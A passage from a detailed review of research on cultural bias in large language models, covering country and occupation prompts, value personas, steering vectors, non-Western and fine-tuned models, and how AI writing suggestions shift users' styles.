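Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, replaced the country in the prompt with a job, as in "You are an average human being working as an accountant". They tested 234 occupations on the same five open models. Most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side of the map, many of them clustered closely around Protestant Europe. Among these, product designers, computer scientists and therapists leaned strongly toward self-expression, while accountants, insurers and cybersecurity analysts were more secular and closer to East Asia. Pastors moved toward the traditional end, near Latin America. Hardly any occupation came close to the average position of African and Islamic countries.

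This map has no survey data from real accountants or pastors, so the study cannot show whether the differences between jobs are accurate. The narrow range is more informative, because most of the world's police officers live outside the West, and a model simulating a typical officer should often have given non-Western answers. Eren and colleagues had ChatGPT draw up the list of jobs, which may also have tilted the list toward occupations common in rich countries.

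A person's country or job is only an indirect clue to their values, so Abels and colleagues described the values directly. They took real survey respondents from a country, turned each person's answers to the map questions into short descriptions, and told the model to answer as that person. They averaged the results over many personas and compared them with the country's real answers to other survey questions. Across twelve models and ten countries, these value personas were more accurate than country labels or demographic descriptions in most cases, and they helped most with countries such as Ghana. Adding nationality made only a modest further difference.

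This is a stronger test than one that reuses the same ten questions, but the new questions were not wholly independent of those ten. If someone says that God is very important, their answers to other questions on religion are easier to predict. The method also requires survey data from the country, so it suits researchers better than ordinary users. Still, its success suggests that models fail with Ghana partly because they represent Ghanaian values poorly, and that they can apply the right values once a prompt states them.

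Even with value personas, the models' answers varied much less than people's. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it also moves the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore adjust the probability pₖ of each option k, whose value on the scale is rₖ, to

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

where T sets the spread and β restores the original average. Suppose a model gives the options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 2, 28 and 70 per cent, an average of 2.68. A temperature of 2 changes these to about 9, 35 and 56 per cent and lowers the average to 2.46. Choosing β to bring the average back to 2.68 gives 3.6, 24.8 and 71.6 per cent, which puts slightly more weight on both ends than the original did. After this correction, with T fitted on other questions, the spread of the models' answers came much closer to that of real populations. It works on the model's output probabilities,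 though, so nobody can achieve it by rewording a prompt.

### Advice for someone in a named country

In these experiments, researchers ask a model to imitate other people. Pourdavood instead tested whether naming the user's country changes the advice a model gives. He rewrote his 55 survey questions as personal dilemmas. The question about homosexuality, for example, became a request from a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out and whose relatives disagreed about how to respond. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each dilemma once with no country named and once for each of twelve countries, named in a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Another copy of Claude then placed the advice on the original survey scale. A human coder checked 40 of these judgements and never differed by more than one point.

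The country made almost no difference to the substance. Pourdavood reports the change as an effect size, which is the change divided by a measure of the usual variation. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small. The average across the twelve countries, ignoring direction, was 0.108, and the largest was 0.174, for Bangladesh.

Those averages may understate the change, because the survey scales run in different directions. A high number means tolerance on the question about homosexuality but intolerance on the one about same-sex parents, so a conservative shift on both would partly cancel out. Counting changed answers avoids this problem. Of 545 combinations of question and country, 138 (25 per cent) changed. Of those, 83 moved toward the country's real average and 55 moved away, a net improvement of 28, or about 5 per cent of all combinations.

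Even this small movement toward local values may be partly due to chance rather than adaptation. Claude wrote only one reply per combination, and its sampling settings allowed random variation. Its usual positions are near the ends of many scales, so a random change would often move it closer to almost any country's position.

Even the change in tone that Pourdavood reports was modest. Claude presented several views and leaned toward one in 61 per cent of replies, gave a direct recommendation in 30 per cent, and left the matter to the user's culture or values in only 3.5 per cent. These proportions were much the same for Egypt and Nigeria as for Sweden and Germany. The subject mattered far more than the country. Claude gave a direct recommendation in 80 per cent of replies about gender and family, but in 13 per cent of those about moral questions such as abortion.

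Jeripity Venkata's audit of 840 answers found large shifts toward collectivism when prompts included a sentence such as "I am from India", with effect sizes of 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 1.21 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the baseline for each figure is only ten answers to prompts that named no country, and Claude's shift could be due to chance.

### Playing a respondent and giving advice

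Cultural prompting brought GPT-4o's answers almost all the way to Jordan's, while naming Egypt barely changed Claude's. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model playing an average Jordanian has to predict what other people would say, so varying its answers by country makes them more accurate. Advising a Jordanian requires the model to decide what would be good for that person. A family doctor who has moved from Oslo to Amman may know what most of her patients think about divorce and still give them the advice she would have given in Oslo.

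The wording also matters. "I'm writing to you from Egypt" gives the location of the user, who could be a foreigner working there, while "I am from India" describes the user's background. Neither is an instruction, whereas "You are an average human being born in Jordan" is one that the model can follow or disregard. The studies also used different models, which Pourdavood warns confounds his comparison with the earlier work on GPT.

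Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a model three questions about the same dilemma: what an average Egyptian parent would do, what a respected Egyptian elder would advise, and what the user, an Egyptian parent, should do. If the first two answers changed with the country but the last did not, the model would have learned the local view but not used it when advising. If none of them changed, the problem would be missing knowledge. Until such tests are done, a model's success at imitating Jordanians in a survey is poor evidence that it will give Jordanians more suitable advice. Tao and colleagues similarly warn that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in everyday use.

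### Clichés and borrowed scenery

When a country prompt does change an answer, the result can be a caricature. While writing fiction, Assadi, who described Claude as a Berkeley knowledge worker, gave a model a 300-word description of a character, which mentioned that she was half French, and asked it to reply as she would. Its first reply brought up wine and cheese, though nothing had prompted it. When Assadi put the full text of the story into the prompt instead, the model could answer as she would even in situations far from the plot.

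The persona selection model offers an explanation. A short description fits thousands of possible people, and "half French" is one of the few facts that narrow them down, so the language model fills in the traits that most often accompany that label. A full story shows how the character speaks, what she notices and whom she loves, so her nationality becomes one fact among hundreds. Short descriptions can still work for a character like Batman, who appears in a great deal of the fiction the model was trained on. The trial was informal, and the same writer ran and judged it, but the result fits the success of value personas, which also give the model more information than a national label does.

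Veselovsky and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger test. They had models write short stories from 24 prompts, 30 times each, with and without a sentence stating the country. Adding the sentence made the stories more alike in all five models they compared. Average similarity, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. An AI judge also rated the stories written with that sentence as more stereotyped.

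In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like…" with a metaphor from a given culture. They collected 20 answers each for death, time, success, family and freedom in each of five countries, and another 20 per topic with no country specified. Although the prompt told the model to avoid tourist clichés, 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors for death described a clay pot that shatters and releases the air inside it into the sky. Most of the Chinese ones described a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

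They measured variety by the average distance between the metaphors' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. For metaphors about death, the average distance was 0.066 when the prompt named India and 0.191 when it named no country. But naming a country did not always reduce variety. When the prompt named Japan, metaphors for death were slightly more varied than the default ones, at 0.210, and when it named India, metaphors for success ranged from stepwells to handwoven cloth.

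Chang and colleagues conclude that Gemini often expresses a dominant Western framework with local decoration. Their examples fit this poorly, since the pot metaphor comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and the leaf metaphor from an old Chinese idiom. Gemini found concepts that really are Indian and Chinese and then repeated them. Better evidence for a Western framework is that the metaphors it wrote when no country was named were sometimes closer to its American ones than to those for other countries. This was true in six of 20 comparisons, while two showed the reverse and twelve showed no significant difference.

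Barkin's example of a family dispute is a clearer case of local decoration. Readers can miss this failure more easily than a cliché because the local names, dishes and polite forms are all correct.

### Steering instead of prompting

Someone with access to a model's internal vectors can add a steering vector without telling the model anything about the user. Veselovsky and colleagues made one from the average internal vectors for questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and added it as Gemma 2 9B wrote its answers. The table compares questions asked in the local language alone, with steering added, and with the country stated. Accuracy is the share of two-option questions for which the model chose the locally correct answer, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

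| Language | Accuracy: language alone | Accuracy: steered | Accuracy: country stated | Story similarity: language alone | Story similarity: steered | Story similarity: country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 62% | 78% | 88% | 0.367 | 0.359 | 0.400 |
| French | 60% | 67% | 90% | 0.341 | 0.352 | 0.374 |
| Russian | 55% | 74% | 86% | 0.265 | 0.283 | 0.312 |
| Turkish | 56% | 70% | 91% | 0.396 | 0.411 | 0.434 |

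Steering recovered between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the accuracy gained by stating the country, and it kept the stories more varied. An AI judge also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and truer to the culture. A vector averaged over the other countries helped too, raising the Turkish score to 68 per cent. The improvement was similar when every option came from a different country, which suggests that the vector did more than steer the model away from American answers.

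Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built their steering vectors from features like those Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran about 200 statements on each of 22 countries through the model and selected the features that best identified the country each statement was about. They then strengthened the features typical of the target country. Two AI judges compared Gemma 2 9B's steered creative writing with what it wrote after being told "I am from [country]". Steering won 48 per cent of comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24 per cent. It won 53 per cent and lost 17 per cent on the use of less common cultural details.

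The comparison somewhat favoured steering over prompting. Khanuja and colleagues set the strength of steering separately for each country, choosing the weakest setting that scored higher on cultural fit than the prompt did. The prompt was also a single short sentence rather than a detailed persona. Combining the two methods worked best, winning 55 per cent of comparisons with the sentence alone on faithfulness. The results for Egypt show why a prompt may still be necessary. Steering alone won 5 of 25 comparisons and lost 11, but it won 13 and lost 5 when the prompt also named the country. The steering vector apparently contained relevant details without making clear which country they belonged to.

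Other results are less encouraging. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry in a competition on cultural questions, found that steering helped at some layers and hurt at others, with average gains below half a percentage point. The best layer also changed with the wording of the prompt. *YaPO* (2026) suggests that vectors made by averaging may be good enough for short answers but harmful in long texts, where vectors learned from preferences do better. This conflicts somewhat with the good stories that Veselovsky and colleagues got from an averaged vector.

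Most of this work steers a model toward local names, cities and customs, which are easier to score than values. Steering values requires a vector built from examples that differ in values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) builds one by pairing the same dilemma with two opposite choices and averaging the difference between their internal vectors. Applying such a vector to Pourdavood's dilemmas would show whether steering can change advice that stays the same when the prompt names a country. Users of commercial chatbots have no access to the internal vectors, so the developer would have to offer this kind of steering.

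### What changes easily and what resists

Users can most easily change spelling, tone and examples, but in Nayeem and Rafiei's test, asking GPT-4o for British English reduced its use of American English without eliminating it. Naming a country, or even a local dish, is often enough to get local names and facts. A system prompt can ask for short, formal answers without sympathetic openings. Describing a style is safer than describing an identity, since telling GPT-3.5 to match the user's dialect increased the stereotyping in its replies.

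The priorities behind the advice are harder to change, at least in Claude. If a user names only her country, the model has to infer which local values she shares, and she may share none of them. She could instead state her own values, for example "My parents' wishes matter as much to me as my own, and we will go on living in the same house." The results with value personas suggest that this should work better than naming Indonesia, but they come from surveys, and Pourdavood did not test more detailed prompts like this one. Mentioning the shared house should also affect the advice even if the model's values don't change, because it is harder to cut off relatives you live with.

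A single user has little control over how much a model's answers vary from one user to the next. Someone who asks for an Indian metaphor for death gets a clay pot, which may seem an excellent choice, but she cannot know that most other people who asked got the same one.

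## Retrained models and models built outside the West

Training a model on different text changes its weights, whereas prompts and steering vectors do not. If the make-up of that text determines a model's values, models trained mostly on Chinese or Arabic should favor self-expression less than Western models do.

### Chinese and Arabic models surveyed in English

The Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad surveyed in English did not fit the prediction well. Yi-6B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5 averaged 2.8 on the self-expression axis, compared with 3.1 for the six American and European models that have a position on the map. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 1.28, leaned less toward self-expression than any of the four Chinese models. AceGPT, the Arabic model, has no position because it refused a question. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that training data may not explain the Western lean.

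But Chinese developers don't always train their models mostly on Chinese text. Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen 3, the next generation of Qwen, learned mostly from English. AceGPT's developers added Arabic in post-training, after the model had already learned from other text, and because the model refused to answer, we can't tell what its answer would have been. These results are evidence that models don't simply inherit the values of their developer's country, but they are weaker evidence that training text doesn't matter.

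Fanar, a model from Qatar, is a similar case. *WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models open questions on subjects such as religion, tradition and technology, and counted which cultures the answers referred to. Western references dominated Fanar's answers much as they did the other models', and Fanar made only slightly more Islamic references than the others.

### Autonomy, harmony and a selective comparison

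Other comparisons do find a national difference. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a four-page workshop paper, reports that Western models consistently put values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured harmony. This is compatible with the cultural map if the difference is relative. A Chinese model could value harmony more than an American one does and still value autonomy more than most people in China do.

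Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed. Each answer counted toward one or more of Hofstede's six dimensions of culture. For example, disagreeing with the statement about internships counted as accepting unequal power. They concluded that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them.

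Their main comparison used only the statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, which almost guarantees a contrast. If two groups of models agree on 90 of 100 statements, a chart of the other ten can make them look like opposites. The direction of the contrast is still informative, and it matched the difference between American and Chinese people on all six dimensions. But the American models answered in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese, so language may have contributed to the contrast.

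The table shows average scores on four of the dimensions, with all the relevant statements included. The scale runs from −2 to 2, and each model answered in its home language.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Achievement and fixed gender roles | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
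| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

Qwen fits Chinese survey results fairly well, but DeepSeek is more like Llama than like Qwen on three of the four. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may reflect socialist ideas of equality, or that its developers may have had an international audience in mind.

DeepSeek's differences from Western models also depend on the topic. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared its judgements on moral dilemmas with those of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. In Mandarin, DeepSeek rated behaviour in dilemmas about institutions as less acceptable than the Western models did (an average of 2.36 against 2.84), but rated behaviour in dilemmas between individuals as more acceptable (2.12 against 1.79). In English, the gap on institutions shrank (2.71 against 2.94). The study finds that moderation of particular subjects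 in DeepSeek's Mandarin training fits this pattern better than a general Chinese outlook does. DeepSeek's greater leniency about dilemmas between individuals largely disappeared in a second experiment with other model versions and dilemmas.

If a Chinese model closely matched Chinese people's views, that would not prove that the match came from its being built in China. *Whose Values Prevail?*, by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, found that language models leaned toward WEIRD populations but also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. Models of different origins also share other faults. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) compared several of those models with people from 19 cultural contexts and found that the models made moral views look more alike than they are, and that larger models did not consistently do better.

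### Names and dishes in nine Asian languages

A developer's region seems to matter more for local knowledge. In *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) tested four open models in nine languages, including Chinese, Korean, Urdu and Gujarati. Native speakers helped them sort 19,530 names of people, places, dishes, drinks, authors and sports clubs as Western or local. They then took sentences from social media that only a local name could complete, such as "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try…".

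For each sentence, they sampled 50 Western and 50 local names, paired every Western name with every local one, and calculated the share of pairs in which the model gave the Western name the higher probability. This share should have been close to zero, but it was usually between 30 and 40 per cent. It was only slightly higher for sentences that any name could complete, such as "I'm definitely eating … today".

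A model with no preference would score 50 per cent, so these models favoured local names on balance. Their main fault was that they gave too little weight to the word "Korea". Some errors may also occur because some names are better known than others. A model may assign a higher probability to lasagne than to an obscure Korean dish in almost any sentence.

Qwen 2.5 did best of the four in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Naous and colleagues think its developers probably used more text from the region. They could not inspect the training sets, but they found that models did better in languages whose scripts had more tokens in the model's vocabulary. The number of tokens is indirect evidence of how much text in that script the developers had.

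### Why models from different countries lean the same way

Shared web text is the simplest explanation, since even Qwen's developers seem to train mostly on English. It explains gaps in knowledge better than it explains values, which seem to shift during post-training.

Models built in places like Beijing or Abu Dhabi may also imitate ChatGPT or GPT-4, because their developers may train them on conversations those models wrote. The evidence for this is circumstantial. A direct test would train two copies of a Chinese base model, one on conversations written by people in China and the other on conversations written by ChatGPT, and then give both the same survey.

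Testing models in English probably exaggerates their Western lean but doesn't create it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) classified 21 models' answers to everyday requests in five languages. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were both secular and self-expressive. Both tendencies were weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. However, Negru and colleagues found few significant differences between the same model's answers in English and Chinese.

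The lean also appears outside questionnaires. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* made models choose between two courses of action in a dilemma, and all of them leaned further toward secular and self-expression values than they did in a direct survey. In the survey, 40 per cent of Qwen's ratings were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10. Forcing a choice may have revealed a preference or turned a very slight one into a definite answer.

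Post-training could have similar effects in every country if raters everywhere reward inoffensive answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele use this idea to explain why Qwen3-4B matched Chinese respondents so poorly. When asked how important God is, 52 per cent of Chinese respondents chose 1 out of 10. Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 when prompted to respond as various Chinese people. Raters may have treated a low answer as disrespectful, but this is a guess because the study did not test Qwen's base model. It would also explain a bland answer better than a Western one.

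### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If developers' usual training causes the bias, further training might correct it. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this on Qwen3-4B and on Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter model from the Polish open-source project SpeakLeash.

They asked each model to answer the question about God 100 times as each of 63 types of person, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They measured how far the model's spread of answers was from that of real respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1, and picked the five types for which the match was most clearly poor. All five were American for Bielik and Chinese for Qwen.

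For each of these types, they collected about 200 or more World Values Survey questions unrelated to religion. Each training example paired one question, asked of that type of person, with the most common human answer. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training took less than 15 minutes on one chip. Finally, they asked all 63 types about God again. The table shows the change in distance from real respondents, so a negative figure is an improvement.

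| Respondents | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| The five target types | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese people | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved on all five of its targets, but its match with Chinese people got much worse, and the five types of people it matched worst were now all older Chinese people. Its average distance from Chinese respondents rose by 0.077, while its average distance from the targets fell by 0.058. The rise was 50 per cent, which looks dramatic partly because Bielik had started close to Chinese respondents.

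The training seems to have raised Bielik's answers for everyone. Americans and Slovaks both rate God between 6 and 7 on average, so a general increase would make Bielik more accurate for both groups and less accurate for secular Chinese respondents. This casts some doubt on the study's conclusion that Bielik learned about American culture from the other questions. Qwen may have failed because it is small, but it also had fewer examples and a worse starting point. It is hard to tell from only one test question.

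Training a separate adapter for each group would avoid the damage to others, because the developer could switch that adapter off for everyone else. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe two earlier projects that did this. CultureLLM trained an adapter for each culture, and OpinionGPT let users choose among eleven adapters, each with a different regional, political, gender or age bias.

They also cite an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on English text with Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text with Western norms. If that result holds more widely, translating American conversations into Arabic will do little to change a model's values.

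### Preference data from five countries

Hiring raters from more countries may not help if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One rater might prefer a reply that draws on religious faith, and another a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the first rater has to pick one of them, and the data used to train the reward model won't show that she wanted a religious reply.

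To see how often this happens, they had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the four, two to express opposing values and one to balance them. People's choices varied widely within every country, and only 41 per cent of people had preferences within the range of the models' English answers. Part of the variation may be noise, because only about 14 of each person's 20 choices concerned the two dimensions of the cultural map, but that would not explain why the models were so uniform.

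When the models wrote four answers independently, at least one answer expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30 per cent of the time. Asking a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent. The researchers then trained two Llama models toward each set of values in turn. Training on comparisons between ordinary answers barely changed the models, but after training on the varied answers, they expressed the chosen values better than the original models did, usually about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

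An AI judge both chose the preferred answers in that experiment and scored the results. The experiment shows that preference training can teach traditional values if the examples include them, but it doesn't show that Brazilians or Indians would prefer the resulting model. For training on people's own preferences, Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. None of the countries is in Africa, East Asia or the Arab world.

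### Principles written by the public

Members of the public can help write the principles that an AI rater applies, instead of comparing answers themselves. The developer collects proposed principles, turns them into a constitution and trains the model on it as usual. Pourdavood describes an experiment that did this with about 1,000 Americans. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, and its score on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.1 per cent of the unmodified model's.

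That test measures stereotyping of social groups, so the result does not show that the model became less Western. An international version would also need a rule for disagreements. If most voters in Jakarta support a principle about obeying parents and most in Stockholm reject it, the developer can drop it, average the votes or write two constitutions.

### Several cultural viewpoints in one answer

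Developers can also change the output without retraining. Mushtaq and colleagues gave copies of GPT-4o seven cultural roles, including Western, Islamic, African and Indigenous. Each copy answered the same question in its role, and another copy combined the answers into one.

The score measures how evenly a model's references are spread over eight categories, the seven cultures and "others". A perfectly even spread scores 1, and an equal split between two categories scores 0.33. The eight ordinary models averaged 0.13. A system prompt asking for several worldviews doubled this to 0.26, and the combined copies of GPT-4o reached 0.94.

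The last score is a weak measure of quality, because a system with one copy for each culture will mention all seven almost by design. The instructions for the Islamic role, for example, told it to cite the Quran, the Hadith and the scholar al-Ghazali. Mushtaq and colleagues also classed content that referred to no culture as "others", so an answer could score badly for sticking to the question. Seven perspectives may be welcome in an essay on whether museums should return colonial artefacts, but someone deciding whether to put her father in a care home probably wants advice that fits her own family.

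### What developers say about localisation

OpenAI wants to adapt one global model to each country. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* says that governments want AI they can build with the company, "not just systems translated into their language". It describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. This kind of localisation is fairly uncontroversial.

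OpenAI sets limits on such adaptation. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for model behaviour, calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to its mission. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that wording does not cover products that other organisations build on its models.

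Anthropic uses a single constitution for its mainline models. Claude's tone differs between languages, and Anthropic is unsure how many of those differences users would want.

National projects such as Bielik and Fanar start from the local language. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested Bielik, a Polish model, using Slovaks as a stand-in for Poles. Its distance from Slovaks was 0.249, smaller than its distance from Americans, 0.288. But it was closest to Chinese people, at 0.173, so a model built locally may not share the local outlook.

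### What a localised model should match

Most tests assume that a model should resemble the people of a place. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 105 tests of cultural alignment and found that region and language accounted for about two thirds of the ways the tests defined a cultural group. Wu and colleagues also distinguish tests that score a model on matching a group's majority view from those that score it on awareness of the group's diversity.

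A model can match a country's average answer while matching hardly anyone who lives there. Americans rate the importance of God at 6.7 on average, but 39 per cent answer 10 and another large group answers 1. Gemma 3 answered 7 for nearly all of the 63 types of person, so it came close to the American and Slovak averages while barely distinguishing between people. A chatbot that treated every American as moderately religious would serve both Baptist pastors and atheists poorly.

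The objection is more serious for minorities and dissenters, because a model that reflects majority opinion may favour the majority's views over theirs. Reproducing the full spread of opinion is a better goal for simulating a survey, but makes little sense for advice. If 30 per cent of a country thinks that wives should obey their husbands, a model should not therefore say so to 30 per cent of the wives who ask it.

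Offering several views avoids choosing one group's answer, and Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that people within one country want different things. But the developer still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Whether to present forced marriage as one option among several, for example, is a moral choice.

Some fixed values are therefore hard to avoid, and the dispute is mainly about how many to fix. Kan and colleagues favour locally aligned models because a single standard can make cultural differences look like moral defects. A universalist would reply that some local norms are moral defects, particularly for the people they harm.

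Local alignment also raises the question of who decides which views represent a country. Waight and colleagues found that state media make models' answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, and a government that commissions its own version of a chatbot could influence the answers more directly. Letting users choose among viewpoints, as OpinionGPT did, would allow dissenters to avoid the government's view, provided that the government did not control the options.

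## What the defaults do to users' writing and opinions

Users may carry some of a model's values into their own writing and thinking, whatever values its developers choose. The most direct tests of this involve writing assistants, which suggest words that a user can accept by pressing a key.

### Indians and Americans writing with GPT-4o

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest wrote without them. The researchers did not tell GPT-4o to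 favour any culture, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The suggestions made the two groups' texts more alike. The average embedding similarity between an Indian's text and an American's rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A classifier trained to tell Indian from American authors was right for 90.6 per cent of texts written without suggestions and 83.5 per cent of those written with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, while always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55 per cent. Better grammar does not explain this, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

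Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians' and Americans' AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. Indians' writing moved toward Americans' natural style with an effect size of 0.22, and Americans' writing moved toward Indians' with an effect size of 0.12. Both effects are small. Indians may have moved further because GPT-4o pulled their writing toward American writing. Or GPT-4o may have pulled both groups toward its own style, which is not ordinary American prose, and pulled Indians further because they used it more. Its suggestions made up 53 per cent of the Indians' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'. Comparing both groups' texts with essays that GPT-4o wrote alone would help to distinguish between these explanations.

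The texts about Diwali show how cultural detail can get lost. One Indian who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. Another, writing with them, mentioned lamps, sweets, fireworks and new clothes, and called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth", but left out the goddess. The writers are different people, and the second may simply be less religious. But the texts about biryani differed in a similar way. An unassisted writer explained the Malabar style, with nutmeg, raita and date chutney, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

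Indians finished 35 per cent faster with AI suggestions and Americans 30 per cent faster, a difference that could be chance. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians accepted more suggestions to get a similar gain. They divide each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, so someone who writes 0.4 words a second scores 0.1 after accepting four suggestions but 0.08 after accepting five, even if every suggestion was equally useful. Indians also modified suggestions in more of their texts (63.5 per cent, compared with 59.4), which is better evidence of a burden on them, but the gap is small.

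### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

Models with non-Western defaults might have the same kind of effect in the other direction. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American workers each write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first without AI. For each of the other two, they could start from an AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other.

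The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies, per 100 words. The apologetic draft raised the Americans' count by 4.9, and the direct draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.7. Drafts in a group's usual style changed that group's count by about half a marker or less.

This is almost inevitable, because between 87 and 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the drafts. Anyone who keeps that much of a draft also keeps its style, and the change is largest when the draft is least like the person's own writing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people are willing to send under their own names than of any change in how they write.

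The language of the request also seems to affect how direct a draft is. When Sakai and colleagues generated candidate drafts with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three wrote more indirectly in response to Japanese prompts than to English ones. A Japanese worker writing in Japanese may therefore get a draft that partly fits local norms, but an Indian worker writing to her boss in English gives the model no such cue about which norms to follow.

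### From ChatGPT into speech

Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for words that ChatGPT overuses. "Delve" became more common in scientific abstracts soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but scientists can paste in ChatGPT's text without adopting its vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. A later version of the study covers 824,634 episodes that a classifier had screened for unscripted conversation.

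Words come into fashion without any help from AI, so the researchers needed an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used a method called synthetic control. It takes words that ChatGPT's release should not have affected and finds the weighted average of them that best tracks "delve" before the release. The effect in month t is then

gapₜ = yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ xⱼₜ

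where yₜ is the share of episodes containing "delve", xⱼₜ is the share containing comparison word j, and the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. If the weighted average predicts that 1 per cent of episodes will contain "delve" and 1.44 per cent do, usage is 44 per cent above expectation. The comparison words are not synonyms, since ChatGPT might have changed the use of those too.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The same calculation on the comparison words very rarely produced a gap that stood out as much (p = 0.01). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no comparable rise in these words.

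The timing makes ordinary language change an unlikely explanation. But the method can't show whether speakers picked up the words from ChatGPT itself, from articles written with it or from one another. An experiment with 496 people shows that talking to a chatbot can change people's word choices, at least briefly. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures and used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent.

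"Delve" later fell below its expected level, around the time people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. None of these words is distinctively American, so they show that a model can change how people talk, but not that it makes their speech more Californian.

Claims that whole online communities now write alike need more caution. An earlier study by Fengming Liu found that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more similar after late 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while liberals' changed far less. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length and reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups, so most of it came from changes in comment length. Agarwal and colleagues used a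 similar measure, but their texts were of similar length, and the classifier separately supports their finding.

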